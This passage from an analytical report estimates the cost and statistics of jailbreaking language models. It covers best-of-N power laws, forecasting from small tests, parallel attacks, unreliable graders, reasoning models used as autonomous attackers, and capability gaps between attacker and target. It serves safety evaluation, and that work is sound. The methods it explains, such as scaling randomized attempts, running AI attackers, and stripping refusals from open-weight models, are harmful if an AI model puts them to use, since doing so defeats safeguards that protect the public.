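Those sums are far below $14,200, but they are for earlier systems and don't show what an adaptive search would cost against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. They also exclude labour. Three months of full-time work by one person is about 500 hours, or $50,000 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier, so the queries could easily be less than 1 per cent of the total cost of the first success.

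FAR.AI's prices also leave out labour, because they assume that the attacker already has its toolkit. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else the figures show the relative difficulty of attacking different models, not an absolute price. If an expert needed 40 hours to assemble a similar toolkit, at $100 an hour, the first universal jailbreak would cost about $4,058 for Grok 4.5 and $4,278 for Gemini. The next one for Grok would cost $58. Including labour would reduce the difference between the two models from nearly fivefold to about 5 per cent, and Grok's lower price would matter only to an attacker who wanted many jailbreaks or got the toolkit from somebody else.

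Expert labour may be the cheaper way to attack the two strongest models. AISI's experts, who had inside access, often broke GPT-5.6's safeguards against cyberattacks within hours, and $14,200 would pay for 142 hours of work at $100 an hour. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, estimated that a determined expert without inside access needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to a summary of his interview in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

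Two to four weeks at the same wage would cost $8,000 to $16,000. That is close to the published floor, but the floor counts fees for failed attempts rather than wages.

FAR.AI's prices also exclude any costs the defender adds. The $19 example takes about 960 attempts, nearly all of them harmful requests sent to the same company. A search at the floor would take more than 34,000 attempts if every candidate got the full test. An attacker using an ordinary account might lose it long before reaching either number, and would then have to buy new accounts and spend time setting them up.

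The company under attack also influences what each attempt costs. If it halves the price of its model, the dollar cost of the same attack halves, even though the safeguards haven't changed. If a new version reasons longer before answering, each attempt uses more text and costs more, whether or not the extra reasoning makes the model harder to fool. A comparison of two models, or of two versions of one model, therefore needs to include the number of attempts as well as the price, so that readers can tell whether an attack is cheaper because the safeguards are weaker or because the model costs less to use.

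## Many attempts, in sequence and in parallel

The number of attempts an attack takes depends on how often the safeguard fails and whether that rate is the same for every request. Gray Swan's average for GPT-6.2 Astra, one success in 71 attempts, is accurate for an attacker who tries a different request each time and will accept any answer. It can be far off for an attacker who needs a particular request answered, because some requests succeed almost immediately and others take tens of thousands of attempts.

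### A safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts

In the simplest case, a safeguard fails with the same probability *p* on every attempt, whatever happened before. All of *N* attempts then fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the attacker gets at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each attempt independently has a probability *p* = 0.001 of success, the chance of at least one success is 9.5 per cent after 100 attempts, 63 per cent after 1,000 and 95 per cent after 3,000. The safeguard stops 99.9 per cent of attempts, yet an attacker who makes 700 has about an even chance of getting through.

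If the company makes failures ten times rarer, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts. Passwords are easier to strengthen, since one more letter multiplies the attacker's work by 26. To achieve the same increase, the company would have to cut its failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 26,000.

### Requests of unequal difficulty

Real safeguards fail more easily on some requests than on others. Statisticians often describe this variation in *p* with the Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has a shape set by two numbers, α and β. Its mean is α/(α + β). Near zero, the density of requests is proportional to *p*^(α−1), so a small α means that many requests are almost unbreakable.

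Averaging (1 − *p*)^*N* over this distribution gives the surviving share, the proportion of requests on which all *N* attempts have failed:

Γ(α + β) Γ(β + *N*) ÷ [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + *N*)] ≈ (β/(β + *N*))^α

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers between the integers. Once *N* is much larger than β, the surviving share falls in proportion to *N*^(−α). This is a power law, so multiplying the number of attempts by a given factor always divides the surviving share by a fixed factor. With α = 0.5, four times as many attempts halve the share. If *p* were instead 0.001 for every request, every further 693 attempts would halve it.

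With α = 0.5 and β = 499.5, the mean is still 0.001. After 1,000 attempts the surviving share is (499.5/1,499.5)^0.5, or 58 per cent, so the attacker has succeeded on 42 per cent of requests. After 100,000 attempts that rises to 93 per cent. The table also includes a distribution with the same mean and fewer very hard requests.

| Attempts per request | Same *p* for every request | Beta(2, 1998) | Beta(0.5, 499.5) |
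|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.3% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 56% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 97% | 78% |
| 100,000 | ~100% | 99.96% | 93% |

The average failure rate can make the safeguard look stronger or weaker than it is. A rate of 0.1 per cent sounds nearly unbreakable, but in the last column an attacker who tries each request 1,000 times gets 42 per cent of them through. With the same average, the formula for constant *p* predicts that almost every request will get through within 10,000 attempts, but more than a fifth do not. For any given average, more requests stay blocked when their chances of getting through are unequal, because the easy requests account for a large share of the failures but each counts only once.

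In the last column, half of all requests succeed within about 1,500 attempts, but about 8 per cent have less than a one in 100,000 chance of success per attempt. These hard requests make the average number of attempts needed per request infinite, as it is for any Beta distribution with α of 1 or less. So an attacker can't budget for a particular answer by dividing the price of an attempt by the average success rate.

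Repeated failure also suggests that a request is hard. After *k* failures on one request, its expected chance of success drops from α/(α + β) to α/(α + β + *k*), or from 0.001 to 0.00033 after 1,000 failures in this example. An attacker who will accept any answer should therefore move on to another request. One attempt at each of 1,000 different requests succeeds at least once with probability 63 per cent, exactly as in the constant case. An attacker who needs a complete set of answers cannot switch requests in this way. If a task requires five answers of independent difficulty, 1,000 attempts at each will yield all five only about 1 per cent of the time, and 100,000 at each about 69 per cent.

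Allowing repeated attempts can also reverse the ranking of two safeguards. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried 100 harmful requests 100 times each on a small open-weight model. One safeguard stopped 99.8 per cent of attempts, but 12 requests got through at least once. Another stopped only 95.6 per cent of attempts, but 10 requests got through. The first safeguard failed only once or twice on each of its 12 requests. The second failed about 44 times on each of its 10, so most of its failures gave the attacker nothing new.

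### Best-of-N and the power law

The claim that repeated attacks follow a power law goes back to December 2024, when Hughes, Price and colleagues published *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They sent models each of 159 harmful requests up to 10,000 times, making small random changes each time and stopping when one version worked. GPT-4o complied with 89 per cent of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 78 per cent. Sonnet had complied with 41 per cent after 100 attempts, but with only 0.6 per cent when asked once in the original wording. The shape of the curve has had more influence than these percentages, which are weak evidence about the safeguards on a model released in 2026 because both models are now old.

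Hughes and colleagues found that the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of requests broken within *N* attempts, roughly followed

−log(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

When the success rate is high, −log(ASR) is nearly the same as the surviving share, so this is the power law of the previous section. It is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, so it can be extended to forecast the results of more attempts. A line through Sonnet's two results, 41 per cent at 100 attempts and 78 per cent at 10,000, has *b* of about 0.28 and would reach about 88 per cent at 100,000. Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the line to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the final result, at 7,200 or 10,000. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for models that ended with a high success rate.

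A power law is surprising because the chance of surviving should fall exponentially for any single request. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the same data and found that it does. They then proved that the average over requests follows a power law with exponent *b* if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of requests near *p* = 0 behaves like *p*^(*b*−1). The power law therefore comes from the distribution of very hard requests, whose chances of surviving also fall exponentially, but so slowly that they keep the average from falling exponentially too.

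This also explained why Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, was an exception, breaking faster than any power law allows. All 159 requests had succeeded on it within the 10,000 attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the curve.

### Whether the curve bends

In 2026 two groups questioned the power law on different grounds. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that it held when the attack was weak, but that a strong one could add an exponential term, so that the surviving share falls as

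*CN*^(−ν) *e*^(−μ*N*)

In their account, μ is zero as long as some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe. A strong attack can raise the failure chance of even the safest request above some minimum. The requests that survive repeated attempts then no longer get harder without limit, and their number falls much faster. They saw this faster decline on small open-weight models, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to the power law under attack.

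In September, *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) reported that there was no clean power law to begin with. Biroli made up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 harmful requests and measured the exponent at every point along the curve. It rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Doubling the attempts reduces the number of requests that have resisted every attempt so far by about 7 per cent at an exponent of 0.1, and by three quarters at an exponent of 2.

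A rising exponent alone is consistent with the Beta distribution. The exponent implied by (β/(β + *N*))^α also starts near zero and climbs, but it levels off at α. Biroli saw no levelling off, and proposed a distribution in which the logarithm of *p* follows a bell curve. Under that distribution, extremely hard requests are rarer than under any power law, and the exponent keeps growing slowly with the number of attempts.

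Biroli attributes the exponential phase to the size of the test set. With 400 requests, a surviving share below 0.25 per cent corresponds to less than one request. The share then depends almost entirely on the hardest request in the set, and the chance that any single request survives falls exponentially with repeated attempts. When Biroli repeated the analysis on random subsets, the exponential phase began later in larger subsets. Because the phase comes from the test set rather than the model, an attacker with other requests in mind would not see it.

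This accounts well for Biroli's data, but only partly for the results of Halder and colleagues. Their bend appeared when they added specially crafted text to the requests, whereas Biroli used random noise. A strong attack may therefore still give every request some minimum chance of failure. Researchers could test this by running the strong attack on test sets of increasing size and checking whether the bend moves.

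Biroli's evidence is also limited, and doesn't show what the curve looks like for a frontier model behind classifiers. The models had between 3 and 9 billion parameters, and most experiments added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which a user of a hosted model can't do. Biroli also set the strength of the noise so that a typical attempt succeeded 1 to 5 per cent of the time. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* offers a third candidate for the curve. It compares four families of attack and fits success to a saturating exponential of the attacker's computing, a curve that rises quickly and then flattens.

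### Forecasts from a hundred attempts

A company testing a model can rarely run 10,000 attempts per request, so how far it can trust a smaller test depends on the shape of the curve. The obvious method, estimating *p* for each request and putting the estimates into 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, underestimates the success rate at large *N* because it treats any request with no successes in the test as unbreakable. In the Beta(0.5, 499.5) example, 91 per cent of requests would show no success in 100 attempts, so the method could never forecast a success rate above 9 per cent. The true rate is 42 per cent at 1,000 attempts and 93 per cent at 100,000.

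Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead fit a Beta distribution to the number of successes on every request, including the zeros. From the success rate at *n* attempts they forecast the rate at *N*:

ASR(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^α

They tested this with three kinds of attack, two models and two automated graders. Their forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. On GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was weaker than another on the first attempt but stronger by the fifteenth. A ranking of attacks, like a ranking of safeguards, therefore holds only for a stated number of attempts.

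The formula assumes that the power law already holds, which is true only when *n* is well above β. For the attacks that Feng and colleagues studied, β was often below 2, so 100 attempts were enough. But a safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts can have a β in the hundreds. In the example above, the formula uses the 8.7 per cent at 100 attempts to forecast 71 per cent at 1,000, far above the true 42 per cent. Feng and colleagues give a correction that produces the right answer, but it requires a good estimate of β.

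A small test of a strong safeguard may not show how many requests a larger attack would break. Suppose a company makes 100 attempts at each of 400 requests. It would break about 38, 37 or 35 requests under the assumptions in the table's three columns, but chance alone shifts such counts by about 6 either way. The main remaining clue is the number of requests broken more than once, which would be about 2 if all requests are equally hard and about 4 under Beta(0.5, 499.5). The company would have to use that difference of two requests to decide whether 10,000 attempts at each request would break 78 per cent of them or practically all.

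Extending a straight line is no safer. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) note that the points on the line differ in reliability and aren't independent, since they all come from the same attempts. The slope can also change as *N* grows, because a pattern that dominates at small *N* can fade. They too fit a Beta distribution, and suggest spending most of the test budget on the requests that have gone longest without a successful attack, since those determine what happens at large *N*.

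The choice of distribution mattered a good deal on Biroli's data. Biroli's bell-curve forecast, fitted to at most 100 attempts and extended to 10,000, typically misjudged the number of surviving requests by a factor of about 1.2 on two models. The Beta forecast missed by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. With other graders included, a plain power law missed by factors of 1.4 to 20. Once few requests are left, even a large error in their number may change the attack success rate by less than a percentage point. These errors matter most to someone who wants to know how many attempts it will take for the last few dangerous requests to succeed.

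A company that worries about any failure among millions of users needs to know about the easiest requests, rather than count the survivors. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the chance of a harmful answer for each of a few hundred queries and extrapolated from the ten highest. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk of the worst query. Across all their tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a method that extrapolated from typical queries. A forecast with a tenfold margin of error is imprecise, but it is useful for a risk that the smaller test might have missed altogether.

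All these forecasts apply to an attacker who keeps drawing from the same kinds of attempt. Kazdan and colleagues say that their method excludes attacks that learn from earlier attempts, and Biroli's model excludes them too. For an adaptive attacker, *p* can rise from one attempt to the next, and testers can't measure how fast it rises from non-adaptive attempts, however many they run.

### Attempts that repeat each other

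The formulas also assume that attempts are independent. If attempts come in groups of ten that always succeed or fail together, 1,000 attempts give the same chance of success as 100 independent ones. With *p* = 0.001, that chance is 9.5 per cent instead of 63, although the attacker pays the same price.

Repeated attempts help an attacker only if something varies between them, whether the attacker's text, the model's answer or the safeguard's verdict. If a classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text, resubmitting a blocked request achieves nothing. Hughes and colleagues made random changes to the text and, with 500 attempts per request, succeeded on 56 per cent of requests to GPT-4o. That was 22 times as many as when they repeatedly sent the original wording.

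Testers can overlook duplicate attempts in their own data. Zhang and colleagues found that one set of 100 attempts in an early version of their experiment was in effect one attempt repeated, because neither the text nor the model's settings varied. Each response was genuine, so nothing looked wrong. They now recommend counting the distinct responses.

Variation between attempts also makes a success less reliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful version again, it worked only about 20 per cent of the time. A single success is enough for an attacker who wants one answer, but an attacker who wants to reuse the attack needs five attempts per answer on average, and the attack would work three times in a row less than 1 per cent of the time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter measure, which counts a request as broken only if all *k* attempts succeed, so the success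 rate falls as *k* grows.

### Total cost and elapsed time

A thousand attempts cost the same in fees whether the attacker sends them one after another or all at once. If each takes 30 seconds, they take more than eight hours in sequence and about half a minute in parallel. *VEXAIoT* (2026), a study of automated attacks on internet-connected test devices, found that running attacks in parallel cut the elapsed time to roughly that of the longest attack, while the number of tokens used stayed close to the sum across all the attacks.

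An attacker who works in sequence has one advantage, which is being able to stop at the first success. With *p* = 0.001 and a limit of 1,000, this takes 632 attempts on average, while a single batch always uses 1,000. Batches of 100 are a good compromise. They use 664 attempts on average, 5 per cent more than the pure sequence, and finish in a little over three minutes instead of more than five hours.

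Speed matters because defenders need time to notice an attack and respond. If a company takes an hour to do so, an attacker making one attempt every 30 seconds gets 120 attempts. Under the Beta(0.5, 499.5) distribution, that gives about a 10 per cent chance of breaking a given request. An attacker running 100 attempts at once gets 12,000, and the chance rises to 80 per cent. The safeguard and the price per attempt are the same in both cases, so a work factor stated only in money doesn't reflect the difference. Rate limits and bans are meant to keep attackers closer to the slower pace.

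Adaptive search gains less from running in parallel, because each step depends on the result of the last. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated red team at Microsoft that uses the verdict on each test to update its picture of where the target is weak, then uses that picture to choose the next test. Several such searches can run side by side, but the rounds within one search can't. *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), which concerns teams of AI agents and not attacks, gives the general rule that the elapsed time for work done in rounds is the sum of the times taken by each round's slowest worker.

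An adaptive search that needs 40 rounds of 30 seconds takes 20 minutes, however much the attacker spends. Running 100 copies costs 100 times as much and makes none of them faster, although the attacker benefits if one happens to need fewer rounds. But adaptive attackers need fewer attempts. In *GPT-Red*, a 2026 OpenAI paper, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that an attacking model that learned from each reply succeeded more often than one making the same number of independent attempts, and that its lead grew with the number of attempts.

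An attacker can also combine the two by making several attempts in each round. *CHART* (2026) tested this on AI agents that search for information, again not on attacks. Agents that ran about four searches at a time made the same total number of searches in 4.4 times fewer rounds, and were 4 percentage points more accurate. If attacks behave similarly, the 40 rounds might shrink to about nine, and the 20 minutes to less than five. Having to work in sequence therefore protects a safeguard only if the defender can respond within minutes.

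### The cost of checking

We have assumed so far that the attacker recognises every success. In practice, a person or a program has to sort useful answers from refusals, nonsense and plausible errors, and every additional attempt produces another answer to sort.

Whether an attack counts as successful can depend on how the answers are checked. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each of 50 harmful requests 100 times, unaltered, to Llama 2, an old open-weight model. A check that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successful. An AI grader, which also scored how specific and convincing the answers were, counted half of them. For one of the models in Biroli's study, human reviewers confirmed only 14 per cent of the answers that one automated grader had flagged as harmful, or about six false alarms for every real success.

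More attempts don't cure this. If an attempt produces a real success with probability *p* and a false one that passes the check with probability *f*, the share of accepted answers that are real is

*p* ÷ (*p* + *f*)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, so with *p* = 0.001 and *f* = 0.01, only one accepted answer in 11 is real, whether the attacker makes 1,000 attempts or a million. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) showed this for model-written programs checked by software tests. The tests' false positives capped the accuracy that repeated attempts could reach. When wrong programs were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts were free. Acting on false instructions likewise harms an attacker, by wasting materials or raising the risk of discovery.

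Checking the answers can easily cost more than the attempts. At the 5.6 cents per attempt used earlier, 1,000 attempts cost $56. If an expert at $100 an hour spends half an hour on each of the 11 accepted answers, the check costs $550. It also takes one expert five and a half hours, even if the attempts finished in half a minute. An attacker who has neither an expert nor an automated grader like the one in Anthropic's public demo may have a correct answer but be unable to tell which one it is.

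## AI systems doing the attacker's work

An attacker who can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one can ask another AI model to judge. Models can also do much of the other skilled work in a jailbreak. A human red-teamer chooses an approach, converses with the target model, judges each reply and revises the next message. In an automated attack, one model writes the messages, and a second model (or the same one in another role) scores the replies and passes the scores back. A person still has to set the goal and write the attacker's instructions, though the amount those instructions contain varies considerably between experiments.

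### Four reasoning models against nine targets

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used four reasoning models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Before writing each message, these models work through the problem in notes the target can't see. For each of 70 harmful requests, every attacker held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets, without human help. Three AI judges scored the replies from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

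The overall success rate was 97.14 per cent, meaning that 68 of the 70 requests got a top-scoring reply in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Each request was tried in 36 conversations, which produced 360 replies. If every conversation had the same independent chance of success, a chance of only 9.4 per cent would produce the same overall rate. The share of individual replies with the top score ranged from 2.3 per cent for requests about drugs to 7.9 per cent for cybercrime.

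Results for individual targets are more useful to an attacker who wants answers from a particular model, and they varied widely. Across all four attackers combined, Claude 4 Sonnet gave top-scoring answers to 2 of the 70 requests, GPT-4o to 43 and DeepSeek-V3 to 63. DeepSeek-R1, as an attacker, succeeded on 63 requests against at least one target. Qwen3 succeeded on only 9, because it often revealed its strategy to the target or confused its own role with the target's.

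All nine targets were released in 2024 or the first half of 2025, so these percentages are not a guide to the safeguards of late 2026. The experiment is still useful as evidence about the division of labour. Hagendorff and colleagues repeated part of it with DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker. They gave it the same instructions, but only 4 of 900 replies reached the top score. They conclude that reasoning is essential to the attack, but one non-reasoning model is weak evidence for that. Qwen3's poor result also shows that reasoning isn't sufficient.

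The attacking models also had more human help than "autonomous" suggests. The researchers had refined the instructions through extensive testing, and included advice on which approaches to try and how to handle refusals. An attacker told only to jailbreak the target seemed unable to succeed. With the full instructions, the models held the conversations and revised their messages themselves, but they mostly used the approaches the researchers had listed.

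This turns much of the attacker's labour into a one-off cost. If writing and testing the instructions took 40 hours at $100 an hour, that labour would cost $1.59 for each of the 2,520 conversations.

Some models now also help choose the approach. In *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026) gave the attacking models a short description of the task and one fallback to try after a refusal. Claude Opus 4.7 went beyond these instructions and came up with its own arguments. It got a second copy of itself to write the forbidden text in 65 per cent of conversations. The harm was much milder, however, because the attackers were asking for essays against scientific or historical consensus, such as denials of climate change.

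### Automated attacks on current models

The closest counterpart on recent models is *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The study tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests. The attackers were open-weight models of about 30 billion parameters, small enough to run on the institute's own computers, and no human expert took part in the attacks. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

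| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that adapts to the replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed templates | 0.2% | 0.04% | Not tested |

These rates are far below 97.14 per cent, but each is for one type of attack on one model. It is fairer to compare them with Claude 4 Sonnet's result, which was failure against at least one of its four attackers on 2 of 70 requests, or 2.9 per cent. Even that comparison is loose, because the requests, attackers and judges were all different. It gives no reason to think that automated attacks on Anthropic's models have become much easier or much harder.

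The adaptive search did far better than the fixed templates, so using an attacking model helped. On both Fable models, slightly more than half of the search's successes came in the first of three rounds, and Franco found that further rounds added less and less.

Judging was less reliable. During each attack, a single model scored the replies, and the panel of five later reviewed those it flagged. In one set of attacks on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5 per cent of the flagged replies as successes, so an attacker who trusted the scorer would have had more than five false successes for every real one. In another set, the panel confirmed 94 per cent. Its members also disagreed, with one judging 20 per cent of the flagged replies harmful and another 66.5 per cent.

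Fable 5.1 is the newest of the three models and did worst overall, but its attacker was newer too. Franco switched attackers because the original was no longer the strongest available. A better attacker could explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because Fable 5.1 resisted the search better than Fable 5 on requests that endanger children. The switch makes the experiment harder to interpret, but real attackers would switch too.

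### The gap between attacker and target

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured how much the attacker's ability matters. They removed the safeguards from 22 open-weight models, so that none would refuse to attack, then tested more than 600 pairings of these attackers with 29 targets. Each pairing covered 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. They judged ability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

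Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger models were both better attackers and harder to break. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score. The highest success rate that any attacker achieved against a target fell slowly as the target's score approached that of the best attacker, and quickly once the target's score was higher.

They therefore modelled success as a function of the gap between the two scores:

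gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = *k* × gap + *b*

Here logit(*x*) is ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)), which maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. The slope *k* measures how much a better attacker raises the success rate, and *b* sets the success rate when attacker and target have equal scores. Both vary by target. The median line has *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79, so an attacker with the same score as its target succeeds on 31 per cent of requests.

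Panfilov and colleagues used this line to forecast the success of a human attacker of fixed skill, who they assumed would score 0.898 on the test. The table applies their line to increasingly capable targets and adds two AI attackers for comparison. One stays at 0.62, the score of the strongest attacker in the experiment, and the other always has the same score as its target.

| Target's score | Human fixed at 0.898 | AI fixed at 0.62 | AI that matches the target |
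|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 89% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 14% | 31% |
| 0.85 | 49% | 5% | 31% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 0.6% | 31% |

A company that tests every new model with the same people could see their success rate fall from 49 to 11 per cent and conclude that its margin had grown. An attacker who upgrades to a better model whenever the company does would notice no change. The company would learn little from its human testers about its margin against the best model an attacker can obtain. That margin can also shrink without any change to the safeguard, when somebody else releases a stronger model. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open-weight model comes out.

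The best model an attacker can use isn't necessarily the best model in existence, because a model can refuse to attack. In the essay experiment, Qwen3.5-397B never opened by asking its target to deny the Holocaust, so its refusal training protected the target. But Grok 4.20 made every request the experiment called for, and Opus 4.7 made 97 per cent of them. An attacker can also remove the refusals from an open-weight model, as Panfilov and colleagues did.

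The forecast for people is much less certain than the table suggests. It assumes a test score of 0.898, which measures exam knowledge and may have little to do with skill at jailbreaking. Human red-teamers also learn, and carry what they discover from one target to the next. In 2026, AISI's experts were still finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours. The last column of the table is uncertain too, because no attacker in the experiment scored above 0.62. Small differences in score also matter more near the top of the scale, where moving from 0.90 to 0.95 changes the prediction as much as moving from 0.62 to 0.78.

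General ability may also be the wrong thing to measure. Attacking models' success correlated more closely with their scores in social sciences such as psychology than in science and engineering. This fits the idea that these attacks rely on persuasion, but strong models score well on nearly everything, so the correlation can't show which ability is responsible. A company could also train a weak model specifically to attack, and the model's general test score would understate the danger.

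In the same experiments, Panfilov and colleagues also kept the attacker the same and varied the judge, the model that scored the replies. The share of requests with at least one success in 25 attempts hardly changed. A better judge only helped to pick the best attempt. An attacker can therefore search with a cheap judge, but will need a good one, or an expert, to tell which of the 25 attempts really succeeded.

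### Why capability barely predicts robustness

UK AISI's competition, as Davies described it, seems to contradict this, because capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in robustness. In the capability-gap experiment, a curve based on the target's score accounted for 83 per cent of the variation.

Part of the difference comes from which models were included. Panfilov and colleagues left four early Llama models out of that calculation because they were far more robust than their scores predicted, probably due to unusually heavy safety training. The remaining targets ranged from very small models to OpenAI's o3. Ability matters a great deal across such a range, but differences in safety work can easily hide its effect among leading models with similar scores.

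The two results also address different questions, because the gap describes what happens when a stronger attacker takes on a given target, while AISI compared targets with one another. In the formula, a company's safety work mainly affects *b*. Suppose two targets have the same test score, but *b* is 1 for one and −3 for the other. An attacker with the same score will succeed on 73 per cent of requests to the first and 5 per cent to the second. If *b* varies this much between companies, the points on a plot of robustness against capability will be widely scattered, even though every target is easier for a stronger attacker to break.

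The essay experiment shows how large such differences can be. When each model attacked a copy of itself, so that the gap was zero, the success rate was 65 per cent for Opus 4.7, 28 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B and zero for Grok 4.20. These rates depend on skill in attack as well as defence, and Grok was a poor attacker. But Grok was also the hardest of the three targets on average, and Opus the easiest, although Nogueira and colleagues regard all three as frontier models.

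They also tested the effect of a target's size and age. Replacing Qwen3.5-397B with a model from the same generation about a hundredth its size raised attackers' success rate by at most 9 percentage points. Replacing it with a small model from the previous generation raised the rate by 45 to 65 points. They attribute the larger effect to the newer generation's refusal training.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a competition on a related problem, malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Among three Claude models, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable ones, at rates of 0.5 per cent for Opus 4.5, 1.0 per cent for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 per cent for Haiku 4.5. Across companies, however, the model family and its training mattered more than ability. Small comparisons can't settle whether more capable models are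 harder to attack. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a fairly strong correlation of −0.64 between model size and attack success, but with only seven models it was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12).

Targeted effort also explains why a model's safeguards can become stronger in one area and weaker in another. Under Franco's adaptive search, the attack success rate for cybersecurity requests was 11.4 per cent on Opus 4.8. It was 0.6 per cent on Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with classifiers for that subject, and stayed low on Fable 5.1, at 1.1 per cent. For fraud and other economic crime, the rate rose from 2.9 per cent on Fable 5 to 11.3 per cent on Fable 5.1.

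### What an expert's choices are worth

FAR.AI's leaderboard offers a way to measure the value of expertise in choosing which known techniques to combine. Timm and colleagues report that their red-teamer found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search did. The red-teamer tried only half as many combinations, so the gain per combination was even larger.

| | Random: share that worked | Expert: share that worked | Gain per combination |
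|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 6.3% | 77% | 12-fold |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.8% | 46% | 26-fold |

An attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak can find it by random search at an average cost of about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. Even perfect expert advice can't save more than that. At $100 an hour, the saving would pay for 35 minutes of an expert's time on Grok and less than three hours on Gemini, so an attacker can do without the expert on these models.

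Expertise makes a larger difference to the number of requests an attacker has to send. FAR.AI's first round of tests took 40 requests per combination. At the rates in the table, an attacker choosing at random sends about 630 first-round requests to Grok before reaching a combination that works, and about 2,200 to Gemini. With the expert's choices, the attacker sends about 50 to Grok and 90 to Gemini, which gives each company far fewer chances to notice the attack.

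No one has measured how much of this gain an AI system could supply, but the expert's advantage doesn't look hard to copy. It came from concentrating on a few techniques. In the random trials, the five techniques that the expert favoured most relative to random search had all raised the success rate, while five that the expert left out had barely changed it or had lowered it. A program could learn these preferences by tallying the trial results, without understanding why any technique works, though it might miss combinations in which the techniques strengthen one another.

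The expert also found few new kinds of weakness. On Grok and Gemini, random combinations did best in nearly the same domains as the expert's (a rank correlation of 0.93). Skill at combining known techniques gave the attacker no measurable advantage on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, where neither method found a universal jailbreak. To find one, someone would have to devise an attack that doesn't rely on those techniques, which is a different and probably rarer skill.

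Evidence that AI can supply this scarcer skill is only beginning to appear. People spent months developing the automated search that beat two leading classifier systems in February 2026. Researchers are now handing some of such development work to AI. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), automated research discovered vulnerabilities in AI agents already in use. FAR.AI could easily test the simpler skill by having a model choose 500 combinations from the same 67 techniques and comparing its success rates with the expert's 77 and 46 per cent.

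## How fast a margin shrinks as attacker labour gets cheaper

An expert's wage changes little in a year, but the price of the same work from an AI model can fall several-fold. Once a model can do the attacker's skilled work, an unchanged safeguard gets cheaper to break every year. A simple formula estimates when a given attacker will be able to afford to break it.

### The decay formula

Let *g* be the factor by which the amount of attack work that a dollar buys grows each year. If the safeguard and the attacker's budget stay the same, a margin of *M* shrinks to *M*/*g* after one year and *M*/*g*² after two. It reaches 1, where the attacker can just afford the attack, after

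ln *M* ÷ ln *g* years

A hundredfold margin lasts about 4.2 years at *g* = 3 and 2 years at *g* = 10. At *g* = 10, each further factor of ten adds only one year, so a company that wanted to leave a safeguard unchanged for ten years would have to start with a ten-billionfold margin.

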